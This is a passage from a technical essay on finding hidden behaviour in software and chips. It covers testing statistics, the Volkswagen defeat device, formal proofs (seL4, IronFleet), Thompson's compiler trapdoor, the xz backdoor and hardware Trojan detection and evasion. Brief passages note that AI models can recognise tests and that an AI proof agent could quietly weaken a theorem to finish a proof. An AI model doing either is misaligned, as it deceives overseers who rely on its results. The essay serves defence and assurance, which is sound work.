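Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. By this rule, 3,000 clean trials support a claim that failures occur less than once in 1,000 trials.

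For a door, that may be enough. Aircraft makers often have to meet a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

To support that figure with the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one unit. Butler and Finelli use a slightly different requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that the average wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer with no prior opinion about a system sees it run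 for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only one half.

These figures depend on how often the system has to act. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, so tests can't go much faster than real flight. A door controller might handle 1,000 badges a day. If its owner wants evidence that fewer than one badge presentation in a billion wrongly opens the door, engineers could run three billion trials in a simulator, which would take 35 days at 1,000 trials a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made far longer test runs feasible. They warn that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that judges the results is correct.

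That last doubt is especially serious for extra behaviour. The n in 3/n includes only trials in which the tester would have noticed a failure. If nobody captured the network traffic, three billion clean trials are no evidence about whether the software sends messages to strangers. The rule also holds only if the trials resemble future use and the software stays the same.

### The chance that the next test shows something new

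A tester who has seen no failures may still want to know whether the program has behaviour that testing hasn't revealed. Böhme noticed that ecologists have a similar problem when they catch a thousand beetles in a rainforest and want to estimate how many species they have missed. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to a beetle, and the path it takes through the program can serve as its species.

The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, whose wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses to explain it. Let n be the number of inputs so far, and f₁ the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. Then

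chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, imagine that one of the n inputs, chosen at random, had come last. It would have taken a new path only if no other input took the same path, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 paths came up only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 1 in 50,000.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that in a campaign without failures, the same estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a failure, because a first failure would be something new, provided the monitor recognises it. For the million inputs above, the 3/n rule gives a much tighter upper bound of 3 in a million, but Good and Turing's method covers any new behaviour, including paths that cause no error but that a reviewer may want to compare with the specification.

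The method assumes that the fuzzer always draws inputs in the same way. Fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs violate this assumption. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) observe in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that such a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error as it runs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites evidence that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers.

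The estimate can also be too high. When an input first enters an unexplored function, it may reach 50 new pieces of code at once, and a tester who counts each piece will record 50 separate discoveries. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) presents an estimator that accounts for such connections. Testers who stopped when the estimated risk fell below a set level would waste seven times as much time with the older method.

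### When someone chooses the trigger

All these methods estimate what will happen if inputs keep arriving as they did in the test. An attacker doesn't choose inputs that way. Let D(x) be the probability that input x arrives, and let F(x) be 1 if x sets off an extra behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of trouble on each input is

p = the sum of D(x) × F(x) over all inputs x

Suppose the door controller has a trapdoor for one unlisted badge number, K. If a tester picks 64-bit numbers uniformly at random, the probability p that a given test triggers the trapdoor is 1 in 2^64, or about 5 × 10^−20. If an attacker knows K and presents only that number, p is 1. Only the input distribution, D, differs between the two cases.

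Trying all the badge numbers at a billion a second would take about 585 years. A tester who tried random numbers at that speed for one year would have roughly a 0.2% chance of hitting K. If the year passed without a failure, the 3/n rule would correctly put the failure rate below 1 in 10^16. Good and Turing's estimate would be zero if no path had come up exactly once, which would be nearly correct. The attacker, who knows K, would still need only one try.

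Böhme assumes that the rare behaviours a fuzzer has found are a guide to those it hasn't. This is reasonable for accidental flaws, which range from common to extremely rare. But someone who plants a trapdoor can make its trigger as rare as they like, without leaving slightly more common triggers for the fuzzer to find.

A fuzzer that records progress can sometimes do much better than chance. If the trapdoor compares the badge with K one byte at a time, the fuzzer can find K in at most about 2,000 tries, much like the attacker who times the controller's rejections. But a careful programmer could put the badge number through a one-way scrambling function and compare only the result, so that a nearly correct number would give the fuzzer no more progress to record than any other wrong number.

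Testers with access to the code have a better chance, because they can look for the comparison itself. Irvine describes teams that list suspected flaws, investigate the most likely ones, and look for similar flaws elsewhere whenever they confirm one. How well this works depends heavily on the team's skill. In the 1960s, one group of authorised attackers told an operating system's developers that it had hidden something in their code, and the developers still couldn't find it.

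Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1976, in a passage Irvine quotes, that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". This is right for any system with many possible inputs, unless someone adds an argument about the untested ones. It is too strong for very small devices. If a lock has a four-digit code and no memory or clock, 10,000 tests cover every input it can receive.

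Functional tests can expose a security flaw, but a product that passes them all may still have one that only an adversary would trigger. A controller that opens for every badge has a serious security flaw, and a tester would discover it by trying the first unlisted badge, which is an ordinary functional test. Schneier (1999) therefore overstates the case in *Why Computers Are Insecure* when he claims that "no amount of functional testing can ever uncover a security flaw". He is more convincing when he distinguishes random faults from an adversary who causes faults at the worst time and in the worst way.

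### Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

An extra behaviour can also start whenever nobody is testing. In a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of building such software into diesel cars. Official emissions tests took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether a test was under way.

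During a test, the car ran its emission controls properly and met the legal limits. On the road, it switched to settings that made the controls less effective and emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the inputs that set off the extra behaviour had a probability of zero in the laboratory and nearly one on the road. A million clean tests would have supported a very precise claim, but only about cars on rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting what the software did.

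A door controller designed to cheat could use the same trick. Nobody presents 1,000 badges a second at a real door, so the program could detect a test from that speed and keep to its specification. Testers can make this harder by varying the timing and running some trials in a working building, without telling the supplier which ones. Trained AI models can also recognise tests, even when nobody has programmed them to.

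### What finding more flaws implies

Developers and attackers can now use AI models to search for flaws, and a model can read code much faster than a human reviewer. If people find more flaws as a result, many may be old ones that nobody had looked for, so the increase doesn't mean software has become more dangerous. Software may not have become much safer either, because a flaw remains until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and the fix can introduce another flaw.

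Even perfect repairs bring diminishing returns, because common faults tend to show up first and the rest take longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault hardly changes the program's reliability in normal use, but it may matter a great deal for security if an attacker could have found it with the same AI tools.

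The overlap between separate searches can give a better idea of how many flaws remain than the number found. Ecologists estimate an animal population by multiplying the numbers caught in two separate surveys and dividing by the number caught in both. The same method can be applied to flaws in a program. If two AI tools each find 100 flaws and 50 of them are the same, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. Together the tools have found 150, which leaves about 50. If only five are the same, the estimated total is 2,000, and about 1,800 remain.

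This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two models with similar training would probably find and miss many of the same flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A large overlap is therefore encouraging mainly when the tools work in different ways, for example when one reads the code and the other runs it. A trapdoor that neither tool can recognise would not affect the estimate.

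## Proving that a program does nothing else

Nobody can test every input to the door controller, but a proof can cover them all by treating the badge number as an unknown, b. In the same way, we can show that (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 for every x without trying values, because each step of the algebra holds whatever x is. If each step of an argument about a program holds whatever b is, the conclusion covers all 2^64 badge numbers, including the one an attacker would choose.

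### An invariant proof for the door controller

The controller's specification has five variables: *list*, *release* (how many seconds the door opens), *log*, *settings* and *sent* (its network messages). The theorem to prove is that whenever badge number b arrives at time t,

if release′ > 0, then b is in list

list′ = list, settings′ = settings and sent′ = sent

In words, if the door opens, the badge was on the list, and nothing but the lock and the log changed.

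Suppose the list holds n numbers, a[0] to a[n − 1], and the program searches them in order:

1. Set *found* to false and *i* to 0.
2. While i < n, set found to true if a[i] = b, then add 1 to i.
3. Set release to 5 if found is true, and to 0 if it is false.
4. Add the entry (t, b, release) to the log.

The loop in step 2 runs n times, and n could be any number, so the proof can't follow each pass separately. Instead it uses an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass preserves:

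i is at most n, found is true exactly when b is one of the first i numbers on the list, and list, settings and sent have not changed

The invariant holds before the first pass because i is 0, found is false, and b can't be one of the first zero numbers. Suppose it holds before some pass. If a[i] = b, the pass sets found to true, and b is one of the first i + 1 numbers. Otherwise, found doesn't change, and b is one of the first i + 1 numbers exactly when it was one of the first i. Then i goes up by 1, and the invariant holds again.

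The loop stops when i = n. The invariant then implies that found is true exactly when b is on the list, so step 3 opens the door only for a listed badge. Steps 3 and 4 write only to release and log, which completes the proof.

A trapdoor would break this argument. Suppose a programmer changes the comparison in step 2 to "a[i] = b or b = K". The proof has to show that whenever a pass sets found to true, b is one of the first i + 1 numbers. That doesn't follow when b is K, so the proof fails at the line with the trapdoor, without anyone having to guess K. Comparing only the lower 32 bits of each number would make the proof fail at the same line. The proof would also fail for a program that e-mailed the list to a stranger, because that program changes *sent*.

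The theorem also rules out triggers that depend on a date or on two badges in succession, because it holds for every t regardless of what happened earlier. If the program stored the previous badge in an extra variable, the proof would have to cover every value of that variable.

A program that never left the loop would also satisfy the theorem, because it would never open the door. To show that listed badges work, the prover also proves that the loop ends, because n − i falls by 1 on every pass and can't go below zero.

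On a real computer, the log and the list share one memory, so step 4 could overwrite part of the list if the log outgrew its space. The proof therefore needs another invariant, that the two areas never overlap and the log has room for another entry. If the log can fill up, step 4 cannot be proved safe until the designer decides what should happen when it does. Nobody considered this case for the controller that restarts, and briefly releases its lock, when its log is full.

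### Why Rice's theorem does not forbid this

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, seems to make it impossible to prove that a program does nothing beyond its specification.

Suppose a method could always tell whether a controller opens only for listed badges. For any program Q, we could build a controller that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, opens the door to everybody. This controller opens only for listed badges exactly when Q runs forever. The method could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

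Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. The controller's developers need a proof about one program, and they can write that program to be easy to verify. If a clever piece of code blocks the proof, they can replace it with simpler code. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real controller has finitely many states, so checking them all is possible in principle, but there are far too many to check in practice.

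Because of Rice's theorem, most automatic tools return "don't know" for some programs. An analyser is sound if it never wrongly reports that a program is safe. It typically computes a simpler set A that is certain to contain B, the set of the program's possible behaviours. If A ⊆ P, where P is the set of behaviours the specification allows, then B ⊆ P. If A contains something outside P, either the program has extra behaviour or A was too crude an estimate.

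For example, an analyser might track only the range of each variable. It would find that release is always between 0 and 5, which proves that the door never opens for longer than five seconds. It could not determine whose badge opens the door, because that depends on how b relates to the list. A person or a more capable tool has to supply the invariant for that part. An analyser that always returned "don't know" would be sound but useless, so buyers should ask how often a tool gives that result on code like theirs.

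### seL4

The best-known proof about a complete working program concerns seL4, a microkernel from the Australian research institute NICTA. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine everything else. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, with a proof of about 200,000 lines. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof.

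The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does. An executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code is the kernel itself. The team proved that each level refines the one above it, so the C code can only behave in ways that the abstract specification allows. For each pair of levels, they defined when a state of the lower level matches a state of the upper one. They then showed that for every step the lower level can take from a matching state, the upper level has a step that leads to a matching state again. Because the states match again after each step, the argument covers runs of any length.

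The model lets application programs do anything to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. The theorem implies that, if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, loops forever or follows an invalid pointer.

The kernel has more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first of the two refinement proofs. One group makes it safe to reuse memory. Programs access parts of the system through tokens called capabilities, and the kernel keeps a tree of which token came from which. Under these invariants, anything still in use has a token somewhere, and every token for something inside a region of memory descends from the region's token. So if the region's token has no descendants, nothing inside the region is in use. The kernel can check this by looking at one pointer instead of searching all of memory for leftover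 references.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools, and the team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. Early use of the C code uncovered 16 defects before the proof of that code began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144, many of them simple typing errors.

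Changing a verified program can also take a lot of work. The proof was easy to redo after small local improvements, but one new feature, which made up less than 5% of the code, broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### The later seL4 proofs and what they assume

The researchers later proved two security properties of the abstract specification and extended both proofs to the C code. They also checked the compiled program against the C code.

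| Proof | What it says | Effort | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does only what the specification allows | About 20 person-years | The hardware, assembly code, start-up code and cache handling work correctly, and no device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| Integrity | A program cannot change data without permission | 7.4 person-months | As above, and somebody has set up the access rights correctly |
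| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn data without permission | 40.7 person-months | As above, and only the timer can interrupt the processor, no program can destroy a resource shared across a security boundary, and the model includes every channel that matters |
| Compiled binary | The machine code does what the C code says | About 2 person-years | The model of the processor is accurate, and the automatic provers are sound |

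Integrity took less effort to prove because the team could prove it about the much simpler abstract specification, and refinement preserves it. Confidentiality was harder because the team first had to remove visible free choices from the specification, as the refinement paradox would suggest, since a program could have used them to leak secrets. Removing them took 18.5 person-months. The team also had to change how the kernel decides which program runs next, because that decision could reveal what other programs were doing.

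The last assumption about confidentiality is known to be false. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the hardware model does not capture every channel and that the proof leaves out timing. A program can still learn something about another by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work to prove that the kernel can block such channels.

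The proofs also don't cover all the code called seL4. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the full set of proofs for only one board, which has an older 32-bit Arm processor. The version for 64-bit Intel processors has the functional-correctness proof but neither security proof. The company Proofcraft has since completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

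The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, through more than 15 years of tests and use. This is the project's own count, but it is more persuasive because people did find defects in the same period in the versions for several processor cores, the start-up code, and the assumptions about hardware and compilers, none of which the proofs covered.

### Ironclad Apps

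A verified kernel restricts what the programs running on it can do to one another, but it doesn't guarantee what each program does within those limits. If the door controller ran on seL4, the kernel could prevent a faulty display program from accessing the lock, but the door program itself might still contain a trapdoor.

In *Ironclad Apps*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014) tried to close this gap for servers. They wanted someone who sends data to a remote machine to know that the machine can do only what its specification says. They verified everything that ran on the server: the kernel, the drivers, the system and encryption libraries, and four small applications. A proof doesn't help a remote user if the server is running a different program, so they also used secure hardware to let the user confirm which software was running.

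### What the proofs missed

Several of the same researchers later built IronFleet, a verified distributed system that keeps copies of the same data on several servers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found across IronFleet and two other verified distributed systems, Verdi and Chapar. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools, and 11 in or around the "shim layer", the thin unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.

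In more than eight months of looking, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which were the hardest part to write and the main subject of the proofs. Four comparable systems without proofs had 12 known protocol bugs in a single year's reports. The three verified systems were all research prototypes, so the exact proportions don't mean much, but the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

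One failure came from an incomplete specification. If a network delivers the same request twice, a server should normally carry it out only once. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank relying on the proof could have run a server that made the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug.

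Wrong assumptions about the environment caused most of the other bugs. Verdi's shim layer used line breaks to separate commands, but did not check whether a user's text contained any. A user could therefore hide a second command inside the first, and the server would carry out both. The system had this extra behaviour even though its proof was valid. In another case, Verdi's verified code itself crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not account for how much memory the program would need.

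The seL4 team also found that their model contained a false assumption, that a processor never receives an interrupt the kernel has disabled. Under that assumption, code to handle such an interrupt would never run and should be removed. But one of their development boards frequently produced these interrupts, so an engineer who trusted the model could have deleted code that the hardware needed.

The tool failures were rarer but could be worse. If IronFleet's prover crashed, the tool that managed the verification reported success, so it would then have accepted any program, even one that contradicted its specification. The mistake was in a few lines that read the prover's output, not in the prover's logic. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving such tools a false theorem to check that they reject it.

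### What a proof is worth as a probability

A theorem is either true or false, but people who approve aircraft and reactors need to know how likely a failure is. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, connects the two with an idea from Bev Littlewood. Call software perfect if it will never fail, however long people use it. An assessor who has seen a proof may not be certain that the software is perfect, but can say how probable that is. Then

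P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

The first term is zero, because perfect software does not fail. Even if imperfect software failed every time, the second term could not exceed P(imperfect). So

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

Rushby ranks the reasons why software with a proof might still be imperfect. The most likely is that someone wrote the requirements or assumptions incorrectly in the formal language. The second is that the analysis leaves out part of the system. The third, which is much less likely, is that the prover accepts a false theorem. Rushby suggests that, after careful checking, an assessor might put the probability of the first two at around 1 in 10,000 each and the third at 1 in 100,000 or less, for a total of about 2 in 10,000.

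These figures are one expert's judgement about small, simple and thoroughly tested programs. Fonseca and colleagues found at least one bug in each of the three systems they studied, so 2 in 10,000 would have been far too optimistic for those. It seems more reasonable for the door controller's four-step program.

A 1 in 10,000 chance that the controller is imperfect is better than a 1 in 10,000 failure rate, which testers can demonstrate with 30,000 clean trials. A controller that wrongly opened for 1 badge in 10,000 and handled 1,000 a day would let somebody in by mistake about every ten days. If it instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, there is at most that chance that it will *ever* open wrongly. This limit also holds against an attacker, because no input makes perfect software fail.

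Rushby also considers pairs of systems, such as a complicated autopilot with a simple verified monitor. Engineers cannot normally multiply the two failure rates, because both programs may fail on the same difficult inputs. Rushby and Littlewood showed that they can multiply the autopilot's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If each is 1 in 10,000, the pair fails in about 1 case in 100 million. This figure, unlike the other, does not hold against an attacker. Somebody who knows an input that defeats the autopilot can send it every time, and the estimate then depends only on the 1 in 10,000 probability that the monitor is imperfect.

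### When AI writes the proof

Until recently, the main objection to such proofs was the time they took, since most developers can't spend nine times as long on a proof as on the program. AI has begun to change that, because agents can write both the program and the proof, as they did for the security software in *The Prover Is the Judge*.

Nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning, because a proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Published tests on a program as large as seL4 use older models. *PROMISE* (2026) uses seL4's proofs to compare AI provers, but the newest model tested was GPT-4.1. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example of a seL4 theorem that language models failed to prove even after several rounds of feedback from the checker. Neither result is much evidence of what the agents of late 2026 could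 do with the same theorems.

The seL4 project warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". This is a greater risk for software than for most mathematics, because the statement to be proved is usually much longer. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means, while seL4's abstract specification is 4,900 lines long.

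This is the basis for the argument that the specification is now the bottleneck. Machines can check proofs and increasingly write them, but they cannot check that the specification matches what people want, because that is not written down anywhere else. Human effort and the remaining errors should therefore concentrate in the specification. Rushby's ranking supports this, and so does the FrodoKEM routine mentioned earlier, which gave wrong results even though AI agents' proofs about its run-time errors succeeded.

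The evidence from distributed systems fits less well, since only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications. A wrong assumption about the network is arguably an error in the network's specification, but someone who reads only the main theorem won't find it. Engineers have to test the real network and disk to find such errors. Antithesis, a company that sells testing and so has an interest in the claim, likewise argues that production code is only as solid as its implementers' assumptions. Verdi's bugs support that claim.

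Writing the specification for seL4 took about four person-months, roughly a sixtieth of the effort that went into the correctness proof. Getting it right took longer, and the proof helped. While working on the first refinement, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification, roughly half to correct mistakes and the rest to make the proof easier. An AI agent that can edit both the proof and the specification might make the same kinds of change, but it could also complete a stuck proof by weakening the theorem without telling anyone. For the door controller, deleting *sent′ = sent* would be enough. Developers who use such agents should therefore prevent them from editing the specification, the list of assumptions and the checker, or have a person review every change the agents make to these.

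Making proofs easier to produce could also improve specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program at random and then checks whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification probably omits something. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against repeated requests without failing verification. Each attempt requires verifying the program again and often changing another part of the proof to match, so this would be impractical if people had to repair the proofs by hand. If AI agents repaired them, a developer could test thousands of damaged door controllers overnight and read the ones that passed.

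## Checking the compiler, the build and the chip

A proof about the door controller usually covers its source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler translates that text into an executable, a file of machine instructions, and a chip carries out those instructions. If the compiler, the delivery of the file or the chip adds something, the door can open for the wrong person even though the source is clean and the proof is valid.

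### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how to hide a function in a compiler so that no source code contains it. In his example, the compiler made the Unix login program accept one extra password.

A program can print an exact copy of its own source, and that source can include any amount of extra material. Programmers write the C compiler in C and compile each version with the previous one, so a compiler can pass on information that its source no longer contains. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept \v as the code for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The programmer first defines \v as 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. Every later compiler will still translate \v to 11, because the compiler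 that built it did.

Someone could use this to attack the door controller as follows:

1. Add code to the compiler's source that detects the controller's program and makes it also open for badge number K.
2. Add more code that detects the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into it.
3. Compile this once, install the resulting compiler, and delete both additions from the source.

Reviewers could now read every line of the controller and the compiler without finding K. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source wouldn't help, because the installed compiler would put both additions back. The proof in the previous section would still hold for the source, but the executable would contain a trapdoor. One way to extend the proof to the executable is to prove that the machine code matches the source, as the seL4 team did for its C code.

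The attack can fail by accident. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) points out that the next version of the compiler will be clean if its source changes so much that the hidden code no longer detects it. But an attacker can include several triggers in case one fails, or hide the code in another tool that handles programs, such as an assembler.

### Diverse double-compiling

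Wheeler's dissertation develops a test that Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested in 1998. It requires a second compiler, T, from a different origin. Let A be the executable of the suspect compiler and s its published source, and suppose the supplier built A by compiling s with an earlier build of the same source. Write c(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from s. The tester then computes

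stage 1 = c(s, T)

stage 2 = c(s, stage 1)

and checks whether stage 2 is identical to A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 will almost certainly differ from A, because two compilers rarely translate a long program into the same instructions. But if T and A are both honest, stage 1 and A should *behave* identically, since both implement s. Similarly, two compilers may translate "print 2 + 2" into different programs, but both programs print 4. Stage 1 and A are compilers, so both should produce the same file from s. Stage 1 produces stage 2, and an honest A reproduces itself, so stage 2 should equal A.

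If A contains Thompson's hidden code and T does not insert it, stage 2 won't contain it, so the files will differ. If the supplier built A with a compiler whose source differs from A's, the tester uses that compiler's source in the first step.

The test rests on several assumptions:

- T has no hidden code that affects this compilation.
- T interprets the programming language in the way that s requires.
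- The compiler always produces the same output from the same input.
- The tester can trust the computer that runs the test, the program that compares the files, and the way the source and executable were obtained.

The first assumption allows T to be slow, have bugs, or even contain malicious code aimed at other programs. For a corrupted A to pass, T would have to make the same hidden code appear in stage 2, bit for bit. A tester can make this less likely by repeating the test with other compilers, including a private one that no attacker has seen.

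Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. One was a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted, and the test exposed the corruption. Another was version 3.0.4 of GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. After several failed attempts and a correction to the build process, the result matched GCC's executable exactly.

A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so somebody still has to read the source. An ordinary compiler bug or a date stored in the file can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch does not prove an attack.

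### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same executable. If three organisations build the controller's program separately and get the same file, then no attacker has changed that file by tampering with only one of their build computers. A customer can also check that the file they downloaded matches the one others built.

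Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the current time, random numbers, or the order in which the computer lists files. They also have to record every tool and setting they use. Wheeler often found that organisations could not regenerate their own compilers because they had not recorded enough of this information.

Reproducibility does not expose Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because they all get the same corrupted file. It also does not expose tampering in the source package if everyone builds from the same copy.

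### The xz backdoor

In 2024, attackers used a tampered source package to put a backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools for Linux. Many other programs use its library, liblzma. On 29 March, Andres Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that two releases contained the backdoor. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the first had appeared in late February and the second on 9 March.

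The project published its source both in a public repository that recorded each change and in release packages for people building the library. Most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as two compressed test files. The release packages also contained a build script that was not in the repository. When someone built the library from a package, a line in this build script ran a hidden script, which took the code from the test files and added it to the library.

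The script did this only under certain conditions. One was that the build was for a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for distributing Linux software. Freund thought this was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

SSH, the usual program for logging in to a Linux machine remotely, does not itself use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library indirectly. The backdoor then replaced a function that SSH uses to check a user's key.

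Freund had noticed that logins used a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, reported problems. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The system still correctly refused the login, so a tester who checked only that result would have found nothing wrong. Freund traced the delay to the backdoor's search through the program's memory for the functions it needed.

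The most direct check would have been to compare the release package with the public source. This takes some work, because release packages often contain generated files that the repository lacks. Here, the altered build script came from another project, whose version did not contain the malicious line. A distributor could also have avoided the line by building from the repository.

| Check | Thompson's compiler | The xz backdoor |
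|---|---|---|
| Read the public source | Finds nothing | Shows two test files that no test used in the first release, but not the build-script line |
| Rebuild the package with the same tools | Gives the same corrupted file | Gives the same corrupted file |
| Diverse double-compiling | Exposes it if the second compiler is sound | Finds nothing, because the compiler was honest |
| Compare the release with the public source | Finds nothing | Exposes the extra line |

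A digital signature would not have helped either, because the attacker evidently had the signing key, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in the discussion of Freund's report. If the attacker had also put the malicious line in the repository, the two versions would have matched. Someone would have had to notice the line by reading the build script or by asking what the unused test files were for.

### Hidden functions in chips

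All software depends on the chip that runs it. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* says the risk of tampering is growing partly because chip designers use components from other companies and the design process spans the world. A malicious function in a chip, known as a hardware Trojan, can be very expensive to remove because the owner may have to replace the chip.

Engineers describe a chip in a language much like a programming language, and software tools turn the description into logic gates and then a physical layout. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, explains that mature tools can check each later stage against the original description. If the original description contains a Trojan, later stages that include the Trojan will match it and pass these checks.

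Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, proposed looking for circuits that never affect the chip's outputs during testing. Measuring which lines of the description ran is not enough, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Let *listed* be 1 if the badge is on the list and 0 otherwise, let p and q be two control signals, and let the chip calculate *open* like this:

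X = listed if p is 0, otherwise 1

Y = listed if q is 0, otherwise 1

open = X if p is 0, otherwise Y

Three kinds of test together use both alternatives on every line: p and q both 0, only q equal to 1, and only p equal to 1. In all of them, *open* equals *listed*, so the door behaves correctly. But when p and q are both 1, the door opens for everyone.

The method lists all pairs of signals in which one depends on the other, runs the tests, and crosses off each pair whose values ever differ. Here the pair *listed* and *open* remains, because the two signals matched in every test. A plain wire could have replaced the circuit between them without changing any test result, so the method flags that circuit as suspicious.

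Some flagged circuits are legitimate ones that the tests missed. The researchers' system, BlueChip, therefore replaces each flagged circuit with a wire and adds a detector for cases where the original would have given a different value. When the detector finds such a case, software carries out the instruction another way. BlueChip blocked all three Trojans the researchers planted in an open-source processor, and the processor could keep working after two of the attacks.

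A year later, two of the same researchers helped to defeat the method. Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011), in *Defeating UCI*, had a computer search through all circuits of up to three gates for ones that would hide a function without being flagged. Two NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, are enough. Let *refuse* be 1 if the badge is not on the list:

u = p NAND q

open = refuse NAND u

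When p and q are both 1, u is 0 and the door opens for everyone. Otherwise, u is 1 and *open* is the opposite of *refuse*, as it should be. The method flags pairs of signals that are equal in every test. It flags nothing here, because *refuse* and *open* are opposite in every test and every other pair differs at least once.

Sturton and colleagues built one of the circuits from their search into the same processor. The circuit let an ordinary program take control of the machine, and the 2010 method did not detect it. Also checking for signals that are always opposite would catch the two-gate example, but the researchers saw no easy general fix, because the method treats the tests as a complete specification.

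A later tool called FANCI estimates, without running tests, how often each input to a piece of logic can change the result, and flags inputs that almost never do. In a circuit that compares a badge with K, for example, changing one bit affects the result only if the other 63 bits already match, which is true of one combination in 2^63. FANCI flagged all the Trojans in a standard public collection. However, a legitimate comparison with a listed badge has the same property, so an engineer has to review what the tool flags. Other researchers found that spreading the comparison over several steps can evade FANCI. If the chip compares eight bits at a time and stores the result, each bit affects the result of its step in one combination out of 128, rather than one in 2^63.

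### Changes that break no rule

These methods look for functions with rare triggers, but Fern and Kwang-Ting Cheng studied Trojans that can be active much of the time because they change only behavior that the specification leaves open.

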